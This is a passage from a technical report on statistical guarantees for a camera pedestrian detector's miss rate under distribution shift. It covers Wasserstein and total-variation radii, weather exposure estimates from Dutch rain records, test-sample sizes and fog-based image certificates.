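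Published methods for systems under shift often assume a generic ball of distributions. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, use simulator data to compute a region that should contain a real system's states with a chosen probability. The ball's radius, which covers the gap between simulator and reality, is "user-specified". When the radius is measured in total variation, the method gives no guarantee if the radius is as large as the permitted failure probability. With a radius of 0.15, engineers who permit a 20% failure probability must calibrate as if they permitted only about 5%, and those who permit 10% get no guarantee.

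The bottom two rows of the table differ greatly because residual shift can raise the miss rate much more than exposure shift can. Each 0.01 of exposure shift adds at most 0.11 percentage points, since the encounter still takes place in a tested cell, while each 0.01 of residual shift can add a full point, since nobody has tested the detector on the new images. If the target is a miss rate of 3%, which is 0.8 points above the tested average, an exposure shift of 0.073 could use up that margin, and so could a residual shift of only 0.008.

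A residual shift of 0.02 could arise if 2% of pedestrians in every cell wear clothing that never appeared in the tests. But total variation between raw images is a poor measure of this shift. A small change in the camera's exposure setting could alter nearly every image and push the distance close to 1, even if the detector worked as well as before. Hashemi and colleagues apply their radius to the distribution of prediction errors, which are single numbers. The equivalent for pedestrian detection would be to compare the detector's miss rates on old and new images under the same conditions.

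The residual shift must also be averaged over operating conditions. Suppose it is 0.01 in three of the cells but 0.10 on rainy nights, perhaps because reflective clothing matters most there. Its average is 0.0145 under the test shares but 0.028 under the worst operating shares, where rainy nights account for 20% of encounters. The guaranteed miss rate is then 3.85% + 2.8% = 6.65%. Using the test average would understate it as 5.3%.

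The Wasserstein distance gives a different bound for the same shift. Suppose a change from dry to rain counts as a distance of 1, and so does a change from day to night. Moving 0.15 of the encounters from dry days to rainy nights then gives a distance of 0.15 × 2 = 0.30. The miss rate rises most steeply between rainy days and rainy nights, by 9 points over a distance of 1, so the simple rule guarantees a miss rate of at most 2.2 + 9 × 0.30 = 4.9%. This is looser than the 3.85% from total variation because it applies the steepest slope to the whole move. Total variation gives the tighter bound when there are a few coarse cells with a known miss rate in each. The Wasserstein distance is more useful when a parameter such as rain rate varies continuously.

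### Shift inside a cell

The four-cell calculation assumes that the mix of conditions within each cell is the same in operation as in testing, but it may differ. Suppose 80% of the test encounters on rainy nights were in light rain, with a miss rate of 10%, and 20% were in moderate rain, with a miss rate of 20%. The average is the 12% in the table. If half of these encounters in operation are in moderate rain, the miss rate on rainy nights rises to 15%. This exceeds the calculated worst case of 12%, even though the camera, the ODD and the share of rainy nights are unchanged.

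In the formula, this change looks like residual shift because the images differ while the cell stays the same. But rain rate is a declared parameter, so the engineers can fix the problem by splitting the cell or by using the highest miss rate within it instead of the average. Both options require more test data and raise the bound. With light and moderate rain in separate cells, the guarantee from limits alone rises from 12% to 20%.

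### Sampling error needs a separate radius

The radius derived above leaves out sampling error, the gap between P and the finite test sample. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) bounds the distance between a distribution and N independent draws from it. If extreme values are rare enough, the expected Wasserstein distance for a single measured quantity shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. For d quantities, with d greater than 2, the guaranteed rate is only N^(−1/d).

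The rate is slower because data are sparse in a space with many dimensions. Fournier and Guillin divide a cube into about N small cubes, each with a side proportional to N^(−1/d). After N random draws, many of the small cubes are empty, and the probability in them has to move roughly the width of a small cube to reach the nearest draw. Halving the radius takes four times as much data with one condition parameter and 32 times as much with five. No realistic amount of data would be enough for raw images with a million pixel values.

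Chen and Paschalidis turn this result into a formula for the radius, but they note that it contains unknown constants and is of little practical use. For a distribution with finitely many possible values, they also quote an explicit radius:

ε = B × √(2 ln(1/α) / N)

B is the diameter, and α is the accepted probability that the ball fails to contain P. For the four cells, with B = 2 and α = 5%, the radius is 0.049 after 10,000 test encounters and 0.0049 after a million.

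This formula is unreliable for fine grids because it ignores the number of cells. With 1,000 equally likely cells, all at a distance of 1 from each other, and 100,000 draws, the formula gives a radius of 0.008, but the expected distance between the sample and its source is about 0.04. The formula also requires independent draws, a condition that driving data easily violate. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one street contain much less information than 10,000 separate encounters.

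The sampling radius is added to the shift radius. In the four-cell example, the exposure shift contributes 0.30 to the Wasserstein distance, regardless of how many tests the engineers run. The total radius is 0.30 + 0.049 = 0.349 with 10,000 encounters and about 0.305 with a million.

Engineers can easily confuse a radius that covers sampling error with one that covers distribution shift, because both have the same symbol and the same place in the formulas. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Mitigation of Risk of Cascading Failures* (Liu, Amini and colleagues, 2023) designs a controller for systems in which one failure can trigger others, such as a platoon of cars. The paper estimates the disturbances from sample runs and sets the radius with the sampling formula, so the resulting ball covers the error from having few runs. The radius does not account for later changes in the disturbances,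 such as wind stronger than in any of the runs.

In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) conclude that most existing guarantees protect against overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of its training sample, but not against a sizeable shift. They instead bound the error in the new environment. For ordinary training, their bound grows in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions, and they give an example in which this growth is unavoidable. Robust training replaces that distance with the part of it that lies beyond the chosen radius, but adds a penalty that grows with the radius. They note that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible without information about the shift.

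They also compare robust training with *robust satisficing*, in which engineers choose an acceptable loss instead of a radius and then limit how fast the loss can rise with distance. Robust training does better when the size of the shift is known but not its direction, while satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated. The second case is similar to that of a manufacturer who expects a new market to be rainier but doesn't know by how much. Satisficing could help train the detector, but a guaranteed miss rate would still require a limit on the size of the shift.

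*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (Kido, 2022) uses a radius that doesn't shrink with more data. In its example, a state government must decide who should join an employment programme that another state has tested. The government knows the ages and past earnings of its own residents, but not how they would respond to the programme. Kido takes the mix of residents as known and lets the responses in the two states differ by up to a fixed distance. For the detector, this corresponds to knowing ν and setting a radius for the residual shift alone. Kido also assumes that every type of resident in the new state appeared in the trial, just as the four-cell calculation requires tests in every cell.

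### The evidence each part requires

Engineers can use weather and traffic records to bound the exposure shift. These records describe only ν, so to measure its distance from μ, engineers also need to record the rain, light and speed for every test image.

Engineers can find L by measuring how fast images change in experiments with controlled rain, fog and light. The same experiments can show whether r(z) rises smoothly or jumps at some rain rate. A jump would make a Wasserstein bound useless near that point, so the engineers would need a cell boundary there.

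The miss rates come from tests inside each cell. If the detector has never been tested on rainy nights, its miss rate there could be 100%, so the upper bound guaranteed by the limits alone could also be 100%. Rates measured in tested cells still have sampling error. In a test with 1,000 encounters, only 50 would take place on rainy nights, and a 12% miss rate would mean 6 misses, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5% to 24%. A separate calibration for each cell has to account for this uncertainty, which does not show in the average over all 1,000 encounters.

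Monitoring during operation supports the assumption that ν stays within the domain. If 1% of encounters occur outside it and the detector misses all of them, the bound from limits alone rises from 12% to 0.99 × 12% + 1% = 12.88%. Safety standards concern what evidence a manufacturer must present and how much total risk is acceptable, and don't correspond to any one term.

None of this evidence bounds the residual shift, because better weather records only improve knowledge of z, and the residual shift is what remains when z is fixed. To estimate it, engineers have to compare images or miss rates from operation with those from tests under the same declared conditions. Before release they have no operational data, so they must rely on trials in places, seasons and traffic that the original tests left out.

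## Estimating how often each condition occurs

The overall miss rate is an average across conditions, weighted by how often each one occurs, so a dangerous condition adds little if it is rare. Knowing these frequencies therefore improves a guarantee. In the four-cell example, a limit on the exposure shift lowered the guaranteed miss rate from 12% to 3.85%. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a model's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, and calls a careful description of the input probabilities a key requirement when defining an ODD.

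How often a condition occurs can also change the reliability requirement. Pai's example is an aircraft braking system that must recognise No Entry signs on the ground at airports. The safety analysis allows missed signs to cause 4 failures in 10,000 flights, and Pai halves that allowance, assuming an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight. On routes with more signs, the detector would have to be more reliable to meet the same target.

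### Weather records, traffic counts, maps and logs

Much of the exposure distribution ν can come from existing records. KNMI, the Dutch weather service, publishes *Frequency tables 1991-2020*, which show how often each class of wind, sunshine, temperature and humidity occurs at each hour of the day. Road authorities count traffic, maps give the length of each type of road, and astronomers can calculate the hours of darkness years ahead. A company's driving logs add the combinations of conditions its cars drive in. These logs must keep every repetition of a combination, unlike the merged records that Christensen and colleagues use.

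Outsiders usually have less data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates the exposure of Waymo's robotaxis by interpolating between the total mileages the company has announced. Mileage alone doesn't show how much of the driving took place in rain. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a valid comparison of crashes per mile must also account for geography, operating conditions and the ODD.

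Weather records show how many hours are rainy, but for a pedestrian detector, engineers need to know what share of pedestrian encounters happen in rain. Suppose it rains 7.7% of the time and the car meets half as many pedestrians per hour in rain as in dry weather. Rain then accounts for 0.077 × 0.5 / (0.077 × 0.5 + 0.923), or 4.0%, of encounters. Estimating this share therefore requires traffic or pedestrian counts that distinguish between wet and dry hours.

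### An interval for Dutch rain

It rains for an average of 671.7 hours a year, or 7.7% of the time, at De Bilt in the centre of the Netherlands, according to KNMI's *De Bilt, langjarige gemiddelden, tijdvak 1991-2020*. KNMI's earlier table gives an average of 662.6 hours for 1981–2010, so the long-term figure is stable.

Single years vary much more. Compendium voor de Leefomgeving's *Meteorologische gegevens in Nederland* (2015) lists the number of days with at least 1 mm of rain at De Bilt. There were 124 in 1990, 125 in 1995, 158 in 2000, 123 in 2010 and 124 in 2014. The mean m is 130.8 days and the standard deviation s is 15.2. A standard 95% prediction interval for one further year is

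m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The number of years, n, is 5. The multiplier t is 2.78, which allows for having so few years. The interval is 131 ± 46 wet days, or about 85 to 177. If hours of rain vary in proportion to wet days, it rains between 5.0% and 10.4% of the time.

The detector in the first example missed 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 20% in rain. If encounters are equally frequent in both, it would miss between 1.95% and 2.98% of pedestrians at De Bilt, depending on the year. Its tests contained 5% rain, so the exposure shift is at most 0.054. The ODD alone would give a bound of 0.95.

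The interval is rough because it assumes that yearly counts follow a bell curve and because the year 2000 accounts for most of the spread. Thirty yearly values with the same mean and spread would narrow it to between 5.8% and 9.6%. The assumption that rainy hours are proportional to wet days also needs checking against hourly data. Rainfall totals would be a poor substitute for either measure. In 2023, the wettest year on record in the Netherlands, KNMI's *Jaaroverzicht van het weer in Nederland, 2023* shows 42% more rain than normal at De Kooy, on the coast, but only 19% more days with over 1 mm of rain.

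An interval from past years also assumes that the climate and the measurements stay the same. Until 1980, Hong Kong never had more than 388 hours a year with visibility below 8 km, excluding rain, fog and mist, according to Observatory figures quoted by Hong Kong Outdoors. In 2004 it had 1,570, or 18% of the year. Hong Kong Observatory's *Long term trend of the annual number of hours of reduced visibility* reports an improvement after the mid-2000s, but the 2010 total was still well above 1,000. An interval based on the 1970s would have been far too low. Checking conditions against the earlier example ODD would not have revealed the change, because that ODD permits driving in 5 km visibility however often it occurs.

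### Joint frequencies

The frequency of a cell such as "rain, night" is a joint frequency, but published tables often give the frequencies of rain and darkness separately, as *marginals*. If 15% of encounters take place in rain and 20% at night, rainy nights could make up anywhere from 0% to 15% of encounters. With the miss rates from the four-cell example, the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 1.9% to 2.8%.

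*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a method for filling this gap and demonstrates it on automatic trains. The method starts with an *ontology*, a structured list of the things that can occur in a domain, with their properties and relations. It then adds probabilities to produce a *probabilistically extended ontology* (PEON).

The modeller first divides each property into classes, such as weak and strong wind, so that every combination of classes forms a cell. The modeller then takes a marginal distribution for each property from public statistics. For wind in Germany, this can be a Weibull distribution, from which software calculates the share of each class. If the modeller later changes the boundary of "strong wind", the software recalculates the shares.

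Next, the modeller describes how the properties depend on each other. A logical dependency rules out combinations, such as snow in warm weather. A functional dependency describes a tendency, such as temperature rising towards midday and then falling. Software then searches for a *coupling*, a joint distribution that has the required marginals and follows the described dependency as closely as possible. It can use *optimal transport*, the same least-work calculation that defines the Wasserstein distance, with a low penalty for combinations that fit the description and a high penalty for those that don't.

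If rain and darkness tend to occur together, the closest possible coupling puts all the rain at night. Rainy nights then make up 15% of encounters, dry nights 5% and dry days 80%. Real conditions are less tightly coupled, so Wiesbrock adds noise. The software gives each pair of classes, numbered i and j, a starting weight of exp(−β(i − j)²), then rescales the rows and columns of the table until both marginals are correct again. A large β gives the closest coupling, and β = 0 makes the two properties independent, so that rainy nights make up 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of encounters. If dry and day are class 0 and rain and night are class 1, a β of about 0.42 raises the share of rainy nights to 5%, as in the four-cell example.

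Wiesbrock suggests choosing β to match the correlation in measured data or a statistical estimate of it. The method can start from marginals, but basing β on evidence still requires some joint records. An interval for the rain share alone would also omit the uncertainty in β.

The software combines the couplings into a *Bayesian network*, which gives the probabilities of each property once the properties it depends on are known. Wiesbrock adds shared causes, such as season and time of day, to avoid circular dependencies. To generate a test, the software draws a season and a time of day, then weather that fits them, then a track and other objects. Finally, it draws an exact value from each class, so a "fast" train might get a speed of 87 km/h from a range of 50 to 150 km/h. Wiesbrock draws these values uniformly. This is another assumption about exposure, because real trains may spend most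 of their time near the top of the range.

Engineers in the AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary PEON to generate test scenes for a railway object detector. Many of the probabilities in the published example are illustrative, and a detailed trial on a specific AI system is still to come. The method is therefore a practical way to write down assumptions about ν, but its accuracy depends on the statistics and dependencies that people enter.

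### Learning the dependence from data

Engineers with enough joint records can estimate the dependence between parameters directly. A *copula* describes this dependence after each value is converted to a rank between 0 and 1. For example, a rain rate higher than 90% of readings becomes 0.9. Under Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution can be separated into its marginals and a copula. The simulation software *lepidoptera* (2026) relies on this theorem.

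A *vine copula* builds a copula for many parameters from copulas that each link two of them. For rain, visibility and light, it might link rain with visibility, rain with light, and then visibility with light at a given rain rate. Each pair can have a different type of dependence, which matters because two joint distributions can have the same overall correlation but differ in how often the heaviest rain coincides with the worst visibility.

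*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Höhndorf and colleagues (2024) combine vine copulas with *subset simulation* to estimate failure probabilities. Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a series of more common events. If each of six stages has a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before, the final event has a probability of one in a million. The copula removes implausible combinations of conditions, so the simulations concentrate on realistic ones.

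Vine copulas need a lot of data. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and Stefani and colleagues point out that each pair adds quantities that may be hard to measure. They also warn against treating correlation as causation, and note that a copula doesn't reduce the number of tests if a regulator requires every combination to be tested, however rare. Where physics determines a relationship, an exact formula is better than an estimate. In their collision-avoidance example, two aircraft 1,500 feet apart in altitude need about 26 seconds at maximum vertical speed to come within 100 feet of each other, so anything faster can be ruled out without weather or traffic data.

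### How many tests are enough

Multiplying each cell's frequency by a single miss rate works best if the miss rate is the same throughout the cell. Under Wiesbrock's *uniformity hypothesis*, modellers therefore keep splitting cells until the failure rate is likely to be equal across each cell's samples. Wiesbrock admits that modellers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that any approximation of the true frequencies is better than none. This is a reasonable defence of an estimate but not of a guarantee, because the mix of conditions inside a cell can still shift.

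An average failure rate can also hide a group that the system serves badly. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which roughly meets the example's target. The rate for people with dark skin is twice the target, so Wiesbrock requires separate evidence for each group.

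The amount of evidence follows from a short calculation. Suppose the detector's true miss rate is p and engineers draw n test encounters independently from ν. The chance that it detects every pedestrian is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the miss rate is below p, they need enough tests to make this chance at most δ:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, so n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − p) is negative. For p = 1% and δ = 5%, the result is 298.07, so the engineers need 299 tests without a miss. With δ still at 5%, the number is roughly 3/p for small p, or about 3 million tests for a miss rate of one in a million.

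Even a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing such a test by completing 299 encounters without a miss. If the engineers decide in advance to allow one miss, they need 473 encounters. Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning a test that a detector with half the permitted miss rate should usually pass. With a 5% chance each of wrongly passing and wrongly failing a detector, the test needs about 3,130 encounters.

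The 299 tests support a claim only about the distribution the engineers drew them from. If 5% of encounters happen on rainy nights, only about 15 of the tests do. Even with no misses in those 15, the miss rate on rainy nights could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1%, engineers need 299 tests without a miss on rainy nights alone.

### Reweighting old tests

Many companies already have test results, but the mix of conditions in their tests may not match the mix in use. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy on a representative sample is 4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%. Both testers can get this figure by weighting their separate results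 for cats and dogs by these proportions.

The general method compares two PEONs with the same cells, one for the tests and one for operation. Engineers weight each test result by its cell's probability in operation divided by the cell's probability in the tests. If the test labels are too coarse for this, they can merge cells in the more detailed model. The exposure shift is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0.33 for the first tester.

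Reweighting corrects the average but doesn't make up for the shortage of data. The first tester's result still depends on only 100 dogs, each weighted by 4.3. The standard error of the corrected accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 representative images. Wiesbrock notes that reweighting changes the statistical significance of the results. Abrecht and colleagues explain that such mismatches may be deliberate, because developers can oversample severe cases to give them more influence. Those samples are useful, but their shares of the data are not estimates of ν.

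Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers use a related correction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims that calibrated its human benchmark by zip code. Matching zip codes accounts for differences between places, but not for differences in weather or time of day.

Reweighting fails for a condition that never appeared in the tests, because calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. Suppose 2% of encounters take place in snow, the company has never tested in snow, and the average miss rate elsewhere is 2%. The overall miss rate could be anywhere from 1.96%, if the detector works perfectly in snow, to 3.96%, if it misses everyone. Leaving snow out and rescaling the other weights would give 2% and hide this uncertainty. Better weather records cannot narrow the range while snow remains 2% of encounters, so the company has to test in snow or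 keep the car out of it.

### When the service changes

When a robotaxi company enters a new city, ν becomes a mixture of the two cities' exposure distributions. If the new city supplies a share w of all encounters, the total variation distance between the fleet's old and new distributions is w times the distance between the two cities' distributions. Suppose rain accounts for 7.7% of encounters in the old city and 25% in the new one, and the new city supplies 30% of the total. Rain then rises to 12.9% of encounters across the fleet, a shift of 0.052. A gradual launch keeps the fleet-wide shift small, but people in the new city face the full shift of 0.173 from the first day. A guarantee for the whole fleet can therefore hold while the miss rate in one city is too high.

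A new season has a similar effect. At De Bilt, it rains 5.7% of the time in summer and 8.4% in autumn, so a company that estimated ν from its first summer would underestimate autumn rain by about a third. Extending a daytime service into the night is harder, because its operating logs contain no night driving to reweight. The company can calculate the hours of darkness, but it needs new counts of pedestrians and traffic. It also needs new tests, unless its earlier ones covered the night.

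The car's decisions also change ν. The earlier example ODD limits the car to 70 km/h when dry and 40 km/h in rain. If 25% of its kilometres are in rain and it always drives at these limits, rain takes up 37% of its driving time. A software update that lowers speeds in rain would raise this share, and a new route planner could send the car past more schools or down darker streets. A copula fitted to human driving may not apply to the car, because people and software may slow down differently in rain.

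Engineers can avoid predicting these choices by using frequencies only for conditions that the car cannot control and assuming the worst permitted value for the rest. For weather w and speed s, the bound on the miss rate is

sum over w of ν(w) × (highest r(w, s) at any permitted speed s)

Suppose the highest miss rate at any permitted speed is 2% in dry weather and 5% in rain, and rain accounts for at most 10.4% of encounters. The overall miss rate is then at most 0.896 × 2% + 0.104 × 5% = 2.3%, whatever permitted speeds the car drives at. The 10.4% limit must still allow for encounters added by slower driving or a different route, so engineers have to recheck it after any update that changes how the car drives.

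## How weather and light change sensor data

An ODD can require visibility of at least 500 m, but a guarantee for a detector needs a limit on how much its input pixels can change. L, the earlier bound on how fast images change with conditions, links these two limits. Engineers can calculate L from a formula for daytime fog, but they have no simple formula for snow or darkness, so they often learn from photographs how those conditions change images.

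### From visibility to pixels

Fog droplets scatter away some of the light travelling from an object to the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera, which lays a pale veil over the scene. Koschmieder's model, the standard formula for fog, combines the two effects:

pixel = t × J + (1 − t) × A, where t = exp(−βd)

J is the pixel's value in clear air, and A is the *airlight*, the brightness of the fog. Both run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The *transmission* t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, d is the object's distance in metres, and β is the density of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) used this model to add fog to 20,550 photographs of city streets.

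Suppose visibility falls from 1,000 m to 200 m, so that β rises from 0.003 to 0.015 per metre. For a pedestrian 50 m away, t falls from 0.86 to 0.47. Each of the pedestrian's pixels changes by this difference multiplied by the gap between A and J, which is at most 1, so the change is at most 0.39.

| Distance | t at 1,000 m visibility | t at 200 m visibility | Largest pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
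| 10 m | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| 50 m | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 150 m | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| 500 m | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Very distant objects change less because the lighter fog already hides most of them. The change peaks at about 134 m, and no pixel can change by more than 0.54.

Real changes are usually smaller, because the gap between A and J is rarely 1. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, measured the airlight in more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog. It averaged 0.64 in one collection and 0.86 in another. With an airlight of 0.86, a black coat 50 m away changes by 0.33 and a mid-grey one by 0.14. A coat of the same shade as the fog doesn't change at all, but a detector may still miss its wearer because everything behind them turns the same shade.

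Reciprocal visibility, which gave the example ODD a finite diameter, is also the natural scale for L because β is proportional to it. A pixel showing an object at distance d changes by at most 3d per unit of reciprocal visibility, so L is 150 for an object 50 m away. Between perfectly clear air and the ODD's visibility limit of 500 m, the pixel changes by at most 150 × 0.002 = 0.30 (0.26 by the exact formula). Visibility in metres would be a poor scale because the effect of a 100 m drop depends on the starting visibility. A fall from 1,000 m to 900 m changes the same pixel by at most 0.014, while a fall from 200 m to 100 m can change it by 0.25.

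### The same scene in two fogs

Any single way of pairing images from two distributions gives an upper bound on their Wasserstein distance. The obvious choice is to pair each scene in light fog with the same scene in dense fog. Suppose 40% of the pixels in a typical image show things 10 m away, 30% show things 50 m away and 30% show sky. When visibility falls from 1,000 m to 200 m, the average pixel changes by at most

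0.4 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.39 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.16

This is about 41 levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale. If only 5% of encounters move from the light fog to the dense fog, the exposure shift adds at most 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008 to the radius, or about 2 levels.

The pairing works only if the same scenes occur in both fogs. Mohamed and Huang point out that fog tends to keep vehicles and pedestrians off the streets, so real foggy images also show emptier roads. Engineers can account for this by treating traffic density as a separate condition. The airlight must also stay the same. At a fixed visibility of 200 m, a rise in airlight from 0.64 to 0.86 brightens the sky by 0.22 and a pixel at 50 m by 0.12. The example ODD permits any illuminance, so it doesn't limit this change.

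Rendering fog also requires the distance to every pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues estimated distances from pairs of cameras and had to fill large gaps in the results. Mohamed and Huang used a neural network that estimates distance from a single photograph. On a standard driving benchmark, about 81% of its estimates were within 25% of the true distance. At 200 m visibility, placing a pedestrian at 62.5 m instead of 50 m alters a pixel by up to 0.08, about a fifth of the change the fog can cause. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids this error by adding fog to computer-generated streets, where every distance is known exactly, but those streets differ from real ones.

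Tests on real fog give mixed evidence about the model. Sakaridis and colleagues found that training on their simulated fog significantly improved results on 101 real foggy images. Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on 270,000 images and scored them by mean average precision, a standard measure of detection that ranges from 0 to 1. On simulated fog with 150 m visibility, training in that fog raised the score from 0.264 to 0.319. On 1,140 images of real fog, a detector trained only in clear weather scored 0.065, and detectors trained in simulated fog scored 0.063 and 0.059. The real images came from a different region, which may explain why all three scores were low, but not why training in simulated fog failed to help.

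In 93% of comparisons, participants found Mohamed and Huang's simulated fog more realistic than an older simulation, but detectors trained on it did no better than those trained on the older one. Engineers who use simulated fog to estimate a radius for distribution shift therefore need to measure how much the simulated images differ from real ones and add that difference to the radius.

### Fog is too large for pixel certificates

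A pixel certificate proves that a network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. *DeepCert* (2021) calculated this limit for individual images and compared it with the least haze that made the classifier fail on each image. In its examples, the pixel limits were between 0.002 and 0.006. Fog can change a pixel showing an object 50 m away by 0.39, which is 65 to 195 times as much.

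The same classifiers tolerated much more haze than these limits suggest. *DeepCert* models haze as an even blend of the image with a fog colour, and the verified limits ranged from 0.225 to 0.623. The dense fog in the table corresponds to a blend of 0.53 at 50 m. A pixel certificate has to cover every pattern of change, including noise designed to fool the network, but haze changes all the pixels together in one simple way. The pixel limit was too small to cover fog. It was also a poor guide to which network handled fog better, since for one image two networks had the same pixel limit of 0.002, but one tolerated haze of 0.451 and the other only 0.225.

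### Certificates in transformation space

An alternative is to measure distance by the strength of the haze or the change in brightness. *TSS* (2020) does this for single images, because such transformations change pixels too much for ordinary certificates to cover. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to whole distributions.

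Their method starts with a transformation that has an adjustable strength θ, such as a change in brightness. The distance between two images is the smallest θ that turns one into the other, or infinity if none does. Before classifying an image, the system transforms it by a random amount and then classifies the result once. If the operating distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance ε of the test distribution, then

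|accuracy in testing − accuracy in operation| ≤ ψ(ε)

The function ψ bounds the total variation between the randomised versions of two images, given the distance between the original images. The proof pairs test images with operating images so that their average distance is at most ε. Within each pair, the chance of a correct answer differs by at most ψ of the pair's distance. Because ψ is concave, meaning it rises ever more slowly, the average difference is at most ψ(ε).

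Randomising also solves the earlier problem that S, the limit on how fast the loss rises, is usually infinite on raw images. The chance of success changes gradually when it is averaged over random transformations. The theorem applies without knowledge of the network's internals.

If the random strength is uniform between 0 and a, then ψ(ε) = ε/a, capped at 1. Kumar and colleagues used values of a up to at least 12 for brightness and saturation. One unit of brightness doubles the image's average brightness before rescaling, so with a = 12, a shift averaging one unit lowers accuracy by at most 1/12, or 8.3 percentage points.

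For two transformations, the guarantee doesn't weaken as the shift grows. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, Kumar and colleagues certified 87.9% accuracy under any shift in hue and 87.1% under any rescaling of the red, green and blue channels. For hue, the system rotates the colours by a random angle over the full circle. The result has the same distribution whatever the original hue, so ψ is zero. But the classifier loses the information in the hue, which would be a serious problem for a system that reads traffic lights.

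The same theorem applies to pixels if the system adds random noise to each one, but it works poorly for fog. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If fog changes their average by 0.16, the image moves by at least 8.9, using Kumar and colleagues' measure of distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. To guarantee a loss below 10 points, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 35, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1.

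Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work. Their main condition is that transforming an image by θ₁ and then by θ₂ must give the same result as transforming it once by θ₁ + θ₂. Uniform fog meets this condition because, when distances and airlight are fixed, adding fog of density β₁ and then fog of density β₂ gives exactly the same image as adding fog of density β₁ + β₂.

The resulting certificate would still have little use. If visibility falls from 1,000 m to 200 m in every encounter, ε is 0.012 per metre. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 points, the system would have to add random fog with densities up to 0.12 per metre. In half the images, the added fog alone would reduce visibility to less than 50 m, and almost no light from a pedestrian 50 m away would get through. The miss rate would be very high, and the certificate would guarantee only that it changed little. If only 5% of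 encounters become foggy, the loss is at most 5 points even without a certificate. To improve on that limit, the random fog would have to reach densities greater than the increase in fog density it is meant to protect against.

Later methods mostly extend the certificates for single images. *GSmooth* (2022) covers transformations that don't combine by simple addition, such as rotational blur. *General Lipschitz* (2023) certified 69% accuracy for brightness changes of up to 0.4 in either direction. For a combination of smaller brightness changes and shifts in position, it certified 46%, compared with 2% for an earlier method. A single-image certificate covers every change up to a fixed strength, so an ODD's limits could set that strength without data on how often each change occurs. The theorem from Kumar and colleagues limits only the average change, so it needs an exposure distribution but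 allows a few images to change a great deal.

### Learning the effect of a condition

In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) use photographs to learn how conditions such as snowfall change an image. They need one set of pictures taken in clear weather and another taken in snow, but the pictures need no labels and no scene has to appear in both sets. A generator network G takes a clear picture and a list of numbers δ, usually eight of them between 0 and 1, and produces a snowy version. Training adjusts G until the generated pictures as a group resemble the real snowy ones. Changing δ can then vary the snow from a dusting to a blizzard.

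They used these generators to train classifiers on the variations that caused the most errors. In one test, the pictures showed street signs in haze or snow of severity 0 to 5, and the generator learned from levels 0 and 2. At level 5, the classifier reached 70.1% accuracy in haze and 70.7% in snow. Ordinary training reached 47.5% and 60.9%, even though it also had the labels for the level 2 pictures. On artificially fogged pictures of everyday objects, the generator-based method did worse than a general-purpose method that mixes image distortions, scoring 24.6% against 29.1%.

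Some projects combine physical and learned models. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) uses Koschmieder's formula to add fog with visibility between 300 m and 1,000 m, and a learned generator to turn day into night. Engineers can set the fog to match an ODD's visibility limit because visibility is a variable in the formula. The numbers in δ have no physical units, so a visibility limit of 500 m doesn't correspond to any particular range of δ.

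Physical and learned models also make different errors. A physical model is wrong where its assumptions or distances are wrong, and engineers can often estimate by how much. A learned model can pick up any difference between its two sets of pictures. If the clear pictures come from cities and the snowy ones from mountain villages, the generator may learn to turn office blocks into chalets. Pairing each clear picture with its generated version bounds only the distance from clear pictures to generated snow, so engineers must add the distance from generated to real snow. Training is meant to make that second distance small, but measuring it between sets of raw images is limited by the same shortage of data that Fournier and Guillin described. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that generators for different conditions can be combined, which would help with cells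 such as "rain, night", but their errors can then add up.

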